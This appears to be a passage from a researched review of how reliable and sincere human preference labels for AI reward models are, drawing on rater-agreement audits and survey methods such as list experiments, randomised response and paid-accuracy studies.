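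If every pair had one right answer and raters' errors were independent, agreement of 63% to 77% would mean that each rater was right about 76% to 87% of the time. If raters tended to make the same errors, their accuracy could be much lower.

More recent agreement rates depend heavily on what raters judge. *HREF* (2024) and *TaP* (2025) asked which of two answers was better. Three papers from 2026 asked narrower questions. *EUDAIMONIA* asked whether an answer broke a stated rule, *STATe-of-Thoughts* asked which of two arguments was more persuasive, and *What Users Cannot See* had experts score emotional-support replies on three qualities.

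| Source | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the answer break this rule? | Two raters agree; kappa | 88.9%; 0.76 |
| *TaP* | Which answer is better? | Two raters agree | Close to 80% |
| *HREF* | Which answer is better, or is it a tie? | One rater against the other three | 67.0% (59.5% to 74.3% by category) |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Which argument is more persuasive? | Two raters agree; Krippendorff's alpha | 56.0%; 0.12 |
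| *What Users Cannot See* | How far does the reply soothe, reframe or endorse? | Weighted kappa between experts | 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |

Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters, and weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because some tasks allow ties and some pairs are easier than others. Still, the highest agreement in the table comes from the task where raters had exact instructions about what to look for.

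Strict rules can raise agreement without improving the labels. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount how a University of California team sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting its coders to agree. The coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

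### Anthropic's labels against eight reward models

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) audited Anthropic's preference dataset, which it describes as the most widely used of its kind. For each label, the audit counted how many of eight reward models with high RewardBench scores preferred the answer that the human rater had chosen. All eight preferred it for 37.1% of the labels, four to seven for 37.2%, one to three for 18.7% and none for 7.1%. So at most three of the eight models agreed with the rater on about a quarter of the labels, including 21% of those about helpfulness and 39% of those about harmlessness.

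Some of these labels look like plain mistakes. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed over one that suggested a bed and some toys. In other cases, the two answers were about equally good. When another user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, one answer said it didn't know and the other asked whether the user had a particular type in mind. Neither named a breed, so the label contains no information about which breed is smallest.

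Three new raters then relabelled 40 pairs from each of the four groups, this time with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". Yeh and colleagues examined the cases where no reward model's preference matched the original label and most of the new raters also rejected it, and attributed 64% of them to mislabelling.

The team calls the eight models a "gold" committee, but reward models are trained on preference labels too. Yeh and colleagues say that such models typically learn from sets like UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 supplied the ratings. If human raters and GPT-4 both rate confident answers higher, for example, all eight models may have learned to do the same, and a label that rewarded confidence over accuracy would pass as reliable. The eight were also chosen for their scores on one benchmark, which probably makes them more alike. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about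 two independent ones, and these eight may be no more independent. Their disagreement with a label is a good reason to check it again, as the dog's Christmas present shows, but the 25.8% figure isn't an error rate.

### Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Developers often ask people to compare answers rather than score them because they expect comparisons to be more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's dataset. Thirty-three graduate students scored single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between two answers or said they had no preference. Two students judged each item.

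Neither scoring answers nor choosing between them was clearly more reliable. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices, which also recorded how much better the chosen answer was. When Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into choices, two students gave the same verdict on 54% of items, compared with 59% when they chose directly.

Individual verdicts changed depending on whether students gave scores or chose directly. A student's scores implied the same verdict as her direct choice only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students agreed when choosing directly. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the formats, but on about 12% of items the student reversed her preference. Only about a quarter of the items students disputed most in one format were also disputed in the other. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which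 may have made the verdicts less stable than they would be under a clear rule.

### Non-attitudes and repeated questions

A rater who changes her verdict when only the format changes may not have had a settled opinion. Political scientists found the same problem in surveys. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that when the same Americans were asked the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated over time. On one question, the 1956 answers correlated about as well with the 1960 answers as with the 1958 answers. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the correlation should have weakened over time. Converse inferred that a minority held a fixed view and the rest answered more or less at random.

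Such answers became known as non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and when a survey offers "don't know", the distribution of answers can change a great deal. Christopher Achen disputed Converse's reading in 1975, arguing that much of the instability came from vague questions, which can make a steady opinion look unsteady.

Retests of preference labels also leave it unclear how much information each label carries. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten raters re-judge 75 pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries after three days. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% for choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% for those marked "slightly better". Ignoring ties, the overall rate of 68% would result if 36% of the judgments were fixed and the rest were coin tosses, in which case most labels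 carry no information about what the rater prefers. It would also result if raters leaned towards one answer in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, in which case every label carries some information.

Raters who disagree with one another may each be consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to score the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly about similarity of meaning, with an alpha of 0.33, but when they later saw a pair again with the answers swapped, no rater's score changed by more than one point. A one-point tolerance is lenient on a five-point scale, but these raters seem to have had different standards and applied them consistently.

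### Conflicting scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for non-attitudes. The first, PRISM (2024), contains scores out of 100 that people gave to chatbot replies in conversation. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 user requests, rather than chatbot replies, from 0 to 100.

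Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither figure is a true test-retest measure. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies. In the rest, the replies differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix also gives a rate of about 55% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, from a much larger pool of nearly 44,000 pairs, with no explanation of why the two pools differ so much.

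The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves interpret four of the pairs as differing in substance, so a careful rater should score the two prompts in each of those pairs differently. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results are score gaps on these four pairs in the direction the researchers expected.

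The three pairs of requests judged equivalent are better evidence of consistency. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. The average scores for these two requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so part of the difference comes from wording that pushed raters in the same direction.

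Ghafouri and colleagues then took 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person had scored an identical reply, from the same model to an identical prompt, and sorted them by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
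- Four were measurement artifacts, in which the rater seemed confused or inattentive. A reply that merely repeated the user's question got 47 and 1.
- One was a real but unsettled view. A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85.

The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items. The sorting is also questionable, because one criterion was whether anybody could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content. That nearly guarantees the result that all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar content were classed as non-attitudes. A rater who scores a greeting at 10 may have no opinion of it, or she may have moved the slider carelessly. The filter also didn't require the rest of the conversation to match, and a reply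 such as "You're welcome!" may suit one conversation better than another. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they cannot observe what raters were thinking and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently here, by grouping the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and taking the ratio of the spread in each rater's scores within a theme to the spread across random groups of prompts. A careless rater would get a high ratio, but a careful one might too, because Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at every level of harm, and a rater who separates mild from severe requests within a theme will give a wide range of scores.

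The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper treats this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, but random noise on a bounded scale could have the same effect. Suppose a prompt deserves an 80 and a rater answers at random half the time. Her random answers average 50, so her overall average is 65, and she looks 15 points more lenient than a careful rater even though she isn't. This explanation works only if most prompts deserve more than 50. Nine of the fourteen prompts in the matched pairs had averages above 50, but they may not be typical. A strict rater who scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100 also has little room to vary, which would link strictness to consistency even without noise.

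Whichever explanation is right, the average is lower than careful raters would produce, and adding more raters of the same kind won't raise it. Ghafouri and colleagues are right about this even if the inconsistent raters are not actually more lenient.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen prompts out of 150 is 11.3%. Adding the 11 gives 18.7%, which is close to the published figure but would combine two opposite filters. The paper doesn't give the denominator or report how many verdicts change when half the raters are removed at random. Some surely would change, because PluriHarms over-samples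 borderline prompts.

Harm ratings are also a weak guide to labels on questions of fact, because no reference answer determines whether a prompt should be rated 80 or 60. Two raters who agree on every relevant fact can still differ by 20 points.

Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent raters by choosing different people. Age, education, income, politics and personality predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost.

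### Task layout

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of layout in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning 917 American raters to five versions of the same task, marking tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets. Raters who saw both questions on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Raters who went through all their tweets for hate speech, then again for offensive language, marked 33.5%.

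The most common label among a tweet's three raters also depended on the layout. For hate speech, the alpha between versions ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. A developer who uses a single layout can't see this effect, because it influences all her raters in the same direction and so doesn't create disagreement among them.

These labels were judgments of tweets, not choices between answers. Kern and colleagues also note that survey researchers have found answers about opinions to be more sensitive to wording than answers about facts. Labels on factual questions may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but the difference may be small for contested questions, because many raters have only an opinion to go on.

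### Raters' working conditions

News reports describe conditions that would make careful checking difficult. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that contractors who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes for each one. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors rating Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They were instead told to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.

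Some workers also use AI to do the task. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of the crowdworkers in their study had used a language model to write summaries. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, so the share may be different for preference labels. If many raters ask the same chatbot which answer is true, they will copy its mistakes and agree with each other more often.

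Nobody outside the companies can say how much any of this affects the labels. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, public datasets seldom record how long raters spent on a task, how heavy their workload was or what they had seen beforehand. Most public evidence of strain among these workers concerns content moderation and safety labelling, although the same people may rotate between that work and ranking answers. Short deadlines and missing expertise would probably harm the labels most on contested empirical questions, where raters may need to read several sources before judging a single claim.

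### Disagreement as information or as error

Many researchers now object to treating rater disagreement as a defect. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve legitimate variation in labels for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They also argue that reducing several votes to one label creates a false consensus. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

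Xu, Santosh and Plank distinguish variation from error, by which they mean labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. A rater who sincerely believes something false fits neither category. She read the task properly and chose the answer she intended, but her mistake is not a difference in values.

Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement as noise when a task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as deciding whether a piece of language is sexist. Contested empirical questions don't fit this distinction, because they have one right answer but people still draw on their own beliefs to reach it.

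On such questions, the older view of disagreement as error is better. If one rater accepts that human activity is warming the climate and another denies it, at least one of them is wrong, and a reward model that represented both views in proportion to the number of raters who held them would preserve a falsehood. The disagreement is still worth recording because developers can use it to find claims to check against outside evidence. When an answer mixes facts with values, some of the disagreement will be about the values, and that part should not be counted as factual error.

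These audits compare raters' judgments with those of other raters, with reward models, or with their own on another day, but not with the truth. One repeated item in PRISM comes close to a comparison with the truth. A user asked whether you can bury a geocache, a container hidden for others to find, and the chatbot explained the rules, accurately in Ghafouri and colleagues' judgment. The same rater scored that reply 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. If she had scored it 15 both times, she would have passed the consistency check despite giving a low score to a reply they judged accurate.

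## Survey tests of whether people report what they believe

Consistency checks can't detect a rater who gives the same insincere answer every time. Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with questions about drug use, prejudice and vote-buying. Some of their tests give people enough privacy to answer honestly without consequences. Others pay people for correct answers, so that saying something they don't believe costs them money.

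### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, take their example from a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. Interviewers read one group a list of four harmless things that might have happened during the campaign, such as seeing a candidate's posters. A second group, picked at random, heard the same four plus "You received money from a party or politician". The first group reported 1.73 items on average and the second 1.93. Because chance decided who heard the longer list, the extra item should be the only systematic difference between the groups, and the difference in means estimates the share of people who took money:

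$$\hat\pi = 1.93 - 1.73 = 0.20$$

That is 20%, although the interviewer can't tell whether any particular person who answered "two" took money.

For a third group, the fifth item was having voted for a party because it gave them money. Their average was 1.96, which implies that about 23% had done this. That would mean more people sold their votes than received any money, which is impossible. This result is due to noise, since each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points.

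This imprecision is the main drawback of the method. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. A direct yes-or-no question to the same 2,000 people has a standard error of about 1.1 points if half of them say yes. Using the variation in typical lists, Blair and colleagues get 4.1 points for the list and calculate that it would take 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question to 2,000. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one of them, roughly halves the variance.

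The method also assumes that the extra item doesn't change how people count the others, and that they count honestly. Someone to whom every item applies would reveal her answer by giving the full count, so she may report one fewer. And because a list can only hide answers from other people, it doesn't help when respondents avoid admitting the truth to themselves.

### Randomised response

In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed using chance to protect survey respondents' privacy. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people doubt that human activity is warming the climate. Each person privately uses a spinner that lands on "I doubt it" with probability *p* and on "I don't doubt it" otherwise. They then say "yes" if the statement is true of them and "no" if it isn't. The interviewer hears the answer but doesn't see which statement the spinner landed on.

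If π is the share of doubters, the share of people who say yes is

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{\lambda + p - 1}{2p - 1}$$

With *p* = 0.7 and 42% saying yes, the estimate is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. A researcher can infer little about a person from a "yes", because half of the yes answers (21 points) come from doubters who got the first statement and half from non-doubters who got the second.

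Protecting privacy again makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 people, the standard error is about 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for a direct question. Moving *p* closer to one half protects people better but makes the estimate noisier, and at one half the answers contain no information.

In a simpler version, people toss a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer honestly. If π is the share of people whose honest answer is yes, the share who say yes is λ = ½ + ½π, so π = 2λ − 1. Both versions assume that people understand the instructions, actually spin or toss, and follow the result.

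### Endorsement experiments and social desirability scales

An endorsement experiment measures a sensitive opinion without asking for it. The researcher asks one group to rate a politician, and asks a second group to rate him after telling them that he campaigned for some policy. If the second group rates him lower, people in that group presumably dislike the policy. This protects privacy better than a list experiment, because no rating reveals what a person thinks of the policy. But a drop of a tenth of a point on a five-point scale doesn't directly correspond to any percentage of opponents. The researcher needs a statistical model to estimate that percentage, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model.

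Social desirability scales are meant to identify people who shade their answers. The best known, which Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published in 1960, lists statements such as "I am always courteous, even to disagreeable people." Hardly anyone can honestly claim every virtue on the list, so a high score suggests that a person wants to look good, although someone who really is unusually courteous also gets a high score. Using the scale this way means assuming that wanting to look good is a stable trait and that it carries over to the topic of the survey.

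Blair and colleagues instead attribute these differences between people to who each person thinks will hear the answer. That seems the better interpretation for political facts. A Republican and a Democrat may both want approval, but from different audiences, and a scale of universally admired habits won't show which answer either would give to get it.

### A test against a real referendum

Researchers usually can't check survey methods for sensitive questions because they don't know the true answers. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used an exception, Mississippi's November 2011 vote on a state constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. The day before the vote, 44% of likely voters told a pollster that they would vote no, but 57.6% of voters did so.

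Ballots are secret, but Mississippi publishes the names of people who voted and the vote totals for each county. The researchers surveyed 2,655 voters in 19 counties by telephone and compared their answers with the official result in those counties, where 65.3% voted against the amendment.

When asked directly, 45.4% of respondents said they had voted yes and 30.5% said they had voted no. Most of the rest refused to answer or said they didn't know. Among those who reported a vote, only 40% said they had voted no, about 25 points below the actual share.

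The estimates for the indirect methods can also be calculated from the raw data. The control list had four items, including paying union dues and giving money to a Tea Party candidate, and few people would do both. People who heard this list said that an average of 1.544 items applied to them, and people whose list also included voting yes gave an average of 2.106. The difference gives an estimate of 56% voting yes and 44% voting no, which is hardly better than the estimate from the direct question. With the coin method, 68.5% of those who answered said yes, so the estimated yes vote is 2 × 0.685 − 1, or 37%, which leaves 63% voting no.

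Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted statistical models to each method and compared the estimates with the official count, county by county:

| Method | Average error in the "no" share | Typical size of error in a county | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | −24.9 points | 25.5 points | 19.4% |
| List experiment | −18.0 points | 19.5 points | about 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | +2.8 points | 10.7 points | under 1% |
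| Coin toss | +1.5 points | 6.7 points | 13.3% |

(The typical error is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.)

The 25-point bias is probably near the top of the range, because the researchers chose counties where the amendment had done much worse than support for the Republican candidate for governor would predict. Only about 5% of the people they tried to reach took part, so the sample may not have voted exactly as the counties did. Such a mismatch can't easily explain the differences between methods, because the researchers assigned people to methods at random.

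The list experiment failed a statistical check of its assumptions, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. The coin toss did better than its design gave reason to expect. People were hiding "no" votes, but only someone who had voted no could truthfully answer "no" to the coin-toss question, so that answer revealed their vote. The coin toss also showed signs of trouble. On a practice question about turnout, 65% of those willing to report their first toss said it was heads, and about 8% of respondents gave an answer that couldn't be right, since they had all voted.

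If 65% of people had also followed the heads instruction on the main question, only about 23% should have said no. But 31.5% of those who answered said no, close to the 32.7% expected from a fair coin and the official result. So either most people tossed properly and misreported the practice toss afterwards, or errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed for people who said heads without tossing, their estimate fell to 54.9%, still much closer to the official result than the direct question's estimate.

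### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments from 92 papers and compared each with a direct question on the same subject. The table gives the direct answer minus the list estimate. It uses decimals from *Errata*, a later note correcting the article, where they are available.

| Subject | Expected direction | Average difference | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
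| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too high | +14.2 points | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Too low | −8 points | 13 |
| Vote-buying | Too low | −8.4 points | 19 |
| Turnout | Too high | +7 points | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Too low | +3.8 points | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too low | −1 point | 12 |

For questions about prejudice, the differences were too small to distinguish from zero, which surprised Blair and colleagues. They conclude that the bias is usually below 10 percentage points, and in some areas close to zero.

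A list experiment can measure only the bias it removes. In Mississippi, the estimate from the direct question was off by 25 points and the list estimate by 18, so comparing them would have suggested a bias of about 7 points. If other lists also leave much of the bias in place, the averages in the table are too low. However, 160 of the 166 experiments with enough data passed the check that the Mississippi list failed, although researchers may have left failed lists unpublished.

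Many of the studies were also too small. With 1,000 people, a list experiment is likely to be more accurate than a direct question only if the bias exceeds 5.6 points, and it has an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if the bias exceeds 16 points. Blair and colleagues calculate that the direct question would probably have been more accurate in 98 of the 264 cases. They say that, read cautiously, their results rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most fields.

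None of these subjects is a disputed fact about the world. People know whether they took money for a vote, so the only uncertainty is whether they will say so. But they may have no settled belief about the minimum wage for a list experiment to uncover.

### Paying for correct answers

Americans answer factual questions differently depending on their party. Supporters of the president's party, for example, report a healthier economy than his opponents do. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, an article in the Annual Review of Political Science, notes that scholars have often taken such gaps as more or less direct evidence that Democrats and Republicans believe different things. In 2004, one team concluded from its surveys that Bush and Kerry supporters had "profoundly different perceptions of reality".

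Another possibility is partisan cheering, in which people pick the answer that flatters their side without believing it. Payment can separate the two, at least in principle. Suppose a question has two options. A respondent thinks the answer that flatters her party has probability *q* of being right, a correct answer pays *m*, and she would give up an amount *c* for the pleasure of cheering. She picks the flattering answer if

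$$qm + c > (1-q)m$$

which is the same as *c* > (1 − 2*q*)*m*. Without payment, the right-hand side is zero and she always cheers. If a correct answer pays $1 and she gives the flattering answer a 30% chance, she switches unless cheering is worth more than 40 cents to her. If she gives it a 60% chance, no payment will make her switch, because she already believes it. And if she gives it 49%, cheering worth 3 cents is enough to keep her from switching. So small payments leave some cheering in place, especially among people who are unsure.

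Bullock, Gerber and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes the first. One group answered basic factual questions about politics without a reward. The other answered the same questions, and each correct answer improved their chances of winning an Amazon gift card in a raffle. The first group showed the usual large gaps between the parties, and the gaps were smaller in the second.

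Bullock and colleagues also paid people for admitting that they didn't know. Without that payment, someone with no idea may as well guess in her party's favour. On a question with five options and a $1 prize, a blind guess is worth 20 cents on average, so she does better to take 33 cents for "don't know" unless supporting her party is worth more than 13 cents to her. Paying for both correct answers and "don't know" responses sharply reduced the partisan gap, and many people took the money for not knowing. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, Bullock says that with even slight encouragement to say "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses". He and his colleagues conclude that the gap in factual beliefs may be "more illusory than real".

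The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers can shrink without either group knowing more. If both replace a confident partisan answer with "don't know", they stop disagreeing, but neither has given the right answer.

In two nationally representative surveys reported in *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) offered some people payment for correct answers about the economy and showed others an on-screen message stressing that accuracy mattered to the researchers. According to an early abstract printed in Washington Monthly, each treatment cut the partisan differences in answers by about half. The researchers infer that many partisans treat a question about the state of the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them to do otherwise.

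In the 2004 survey, Prior and colleagues told everyone that many people don't know the answers and encouraged them to guess on every question. This instruction may have widened the partisan gap that payment then narrowed, if people who don't know the answer tend to guess in their party's favour.

Later studies of other subjects found much less partisan cheering, in which people give answers they don't believe to support their side. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky tried in several experiments to discourage insincere answers about two rumours, that Barack Obama is a Muslim and that federal officials knew about the attacks of September 11 in advance. Almost as many people still endorsed the rumours. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar (2021) found that most of the partisan gap on factual questions remained when people were paid for correct answers. Matthew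 Graham and Omer Yair concluded that most Republicans who say fraud decided the 2020 presidential election believe it.

These results can be reconciled with the earlier ones. Few people know the unemployment rate, so a small reward for accuracy can easily outweigh a partisan hunch about it. But someone who has heard for months that an election was stolen may actually believe it, and paying her to be accurate gives her a reason to say so. If that is right, partisan cheering should account for more of the error in labels on obscure statistics than in labels on famous controversies.

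### Belief or a guess at the answer key

Paying for correct answers rewards respondents for matching the researcher's answer key, which they may not trust. Suppose someone is 90% sure that unemployment has risen and that the government is hiding it, but sees only a 10% chance that the researcher will count "risen" as correct. If a correct answer pays $1, she expects 90 cents from saying "fallen" and 10 cents from saying "risen", so she will say "fallen" unless answering sincerely is worth more than 80 cents to her. The researcher then counts her unpaid answer of "risen" as cheering, although it was sincere.

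Paying for correct answers can therefore lead researchers to underestimate cheering, because small sums don't persuade everyone to stop, or to overestimate it, because sincere believers who distrust the answer key may give the answer they expect it to reward. Overestimates are most likely on questions where people reject official sources altogether, such as election fraud. This makes the small effects of payment on those questions stronger evidence of sincere belief, since many believers must have expected to lose the money and kept their answers.

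In the experiments by Prior and colleagues, an on-screen message about accuracy offered no reward for matching a key, yet it had about as large an effect as payment. Guessing at the key therefore probably doesn't account for the whole reduction. This evidence isn't decisive, because such a message can also make people wonder which answer the researchers want. The two explanations are hard to separate on economic statistics in any case. Payment can show that a Republican knows the official unemployment rate under a Democratic president, but not that he trusts it.

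A developer who only wants correct labels might not mind if raters match the answer key for money without believing it, since their labels are still correct when the key is right. But when experts disagree on a question, nobody has an answer key reliable enough to justify this approach, and a bonus for matching it would train raters to predict the developer's opinion.

### Agreeing with any statement

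Some people agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts found that this habit inflated estimates of false beliefs in the United States and China by up to 50%.

Researchers can measure people's tendency to agree with any statement by asking half the sample whether they agree with a claim and the other half whether they agree with its opposite. Suppose 30% of the first group agree that a vaccine causes some illness, and 80% of the second group agree that it does not. The two shares add up to 110%. If everyone either holds one of these views or agrees with any statement, then 10% agree with any statement and only 20% believe that the vaccine causes the illness. The 30% from the ordinary agree-or-disagree question overstates that belief by half.

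Hill and Roberts also found that the habit is more common among people with stronger ideological views, which makes ideology look more closely tied to false beliefs than it is.

Pairwise labels are partly protected from the tendency to agree with whatever is shown, because a rater who compares two answers can't agree with both. Ratings of single answers lack this protection, so Coyne's suggested question, whether the rater thinks a given output is true, invites this error. A developer who used it would need to show some raters the true version of a claim and others the false one, and not judge raters by how often they say "true".

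### How firmly people hold false beliefs

People can sincerely report a false belief without holding it firmly. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2023) followed up with people who had said they were completely certain of something false about climate change, vaccine side effects or the COVID-19 death toll, and many gave a different answer when asked again later. Their answers were about as stable as those of people who were certain of falsehoods nobody argues about, such as that electrons are larger than atoms.

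Graham thinks most confident errors on political subjects come from reasoning from half-remembered facts. People who are wrong about the size of electrons probably made their mistake the same way, since hardly anybody has a political stake in the answer. Graham regards wrong answers given with low or moderate certainty as close to blind guesses.

Blind guesses average out in preference labels, but raters who half-remember the same facts will tend to reach the same wrong conclusion. A shared error distorts the average label as much when raters hold it loosely as when they hold it firmly. A loosely held error may be easier to correct, though, because someone working from a hunch has less reason to resist a good source.

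### Testing the raters of AI answers

Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only if they have an audience in mind, think it can learn their answer and prefers a particular one, and expect to suffer for giving another. A paid rater could easily meet all four conditions. The company employing her can usually see her labels, its guidelines give her some idea of which ones it prefers, and she may fear losing work. A volunteer who clicks a thumbs-up at home has much less reason to fear consequences.

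The closest work on raters of AI answers comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who also recommend rewording items and changing their order. These checks don't test sincerity, because a rater who always backs her party or always tries to please her employer would still pass. Using AI judges wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem, since Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) confirmed in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* that language models standing in for survey respondents also lean towards socially approved answers.

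A direct test could borrow its structure from Kern and colleagues, who assigned raters at random to different versions of one labelling task. The developer would start with pairs of answers on publicly contested questions, one true and one false, for which strong evidence supplies the reference answer. She would add pairs on facts with no political side, to catch changes that have nothing to do with politics. Each group of raters would then judge the same pairs under different conditions:

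- One group chooses the better answer, as in ordinary preference labelling.
- Another chooses the more accurate answer, after a message stressing that accuracy matters.
- A third gets the same instructions and a bonus for each choice that matches the reference answer.
- A fourth chooses the more accurate answer with the protection of a private coin toss. On heads, the rater reports the first answer whatever she thinks, and on tails she reports her real choice.

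If 65% of the labels in the coin-toss group name the first answer, then about 30% of the raters really favour it (2 × 0.65 − 1). The individual labels would be useless for training, because half of them come from the coin, but comparing this estimate with ordinary labels would show how far those labels depart from what raters choose in private.

A study would need about 400 raters per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two of the groups that answer directly, if each rater judged one pair. A list experiment would need more than 3,000 raters for the same chance of detecting that difference. Having each rater judge many pairs would reduce these numbers, but less than proportionally, because errors by the same rater tend to be correlated.

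The groups would be informative mainly when compared with each other. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about which answer is better but agree about which is more accurate, raters given the usual instructions are judging something other than truth. If choices change only when a coin toss hides individual answers, raters were probably worried about who could see their labels. If a false answer keeps its majority in every group, the raters most likely believe it, and changing the instructions or the pay for honesty will not fix the labels.

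As a check on the bonus, a fifth group could earn the same money by predicting which answer the developer will count as correct. If these predictions match the bonus group's choices while the coin-toss group chooses differently, the bonus has probably measured how well raters can guess the developer's answer key.

Kern and colleagues also trained a separate model on the labels from each of the five versions of their task, then tested the models on labels from all five. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. These differences are small given how much the labels themselves varied. A developer could do the same here by training a reward model on each group's labels, except the coin-toss group's, and counting how often it scores the true answer higher. This would measure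 how often the reward model learns to reproduce insincere labels, which is when they do the most harm.

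## Experiments that compare labels with known answers

Researchers measure how often sincere raters are wrong by giving them answers already known to be true or false and counting the mistakes. The best-known of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used answers from models that are now obsolete. Current models can probably write more convincing false answers.

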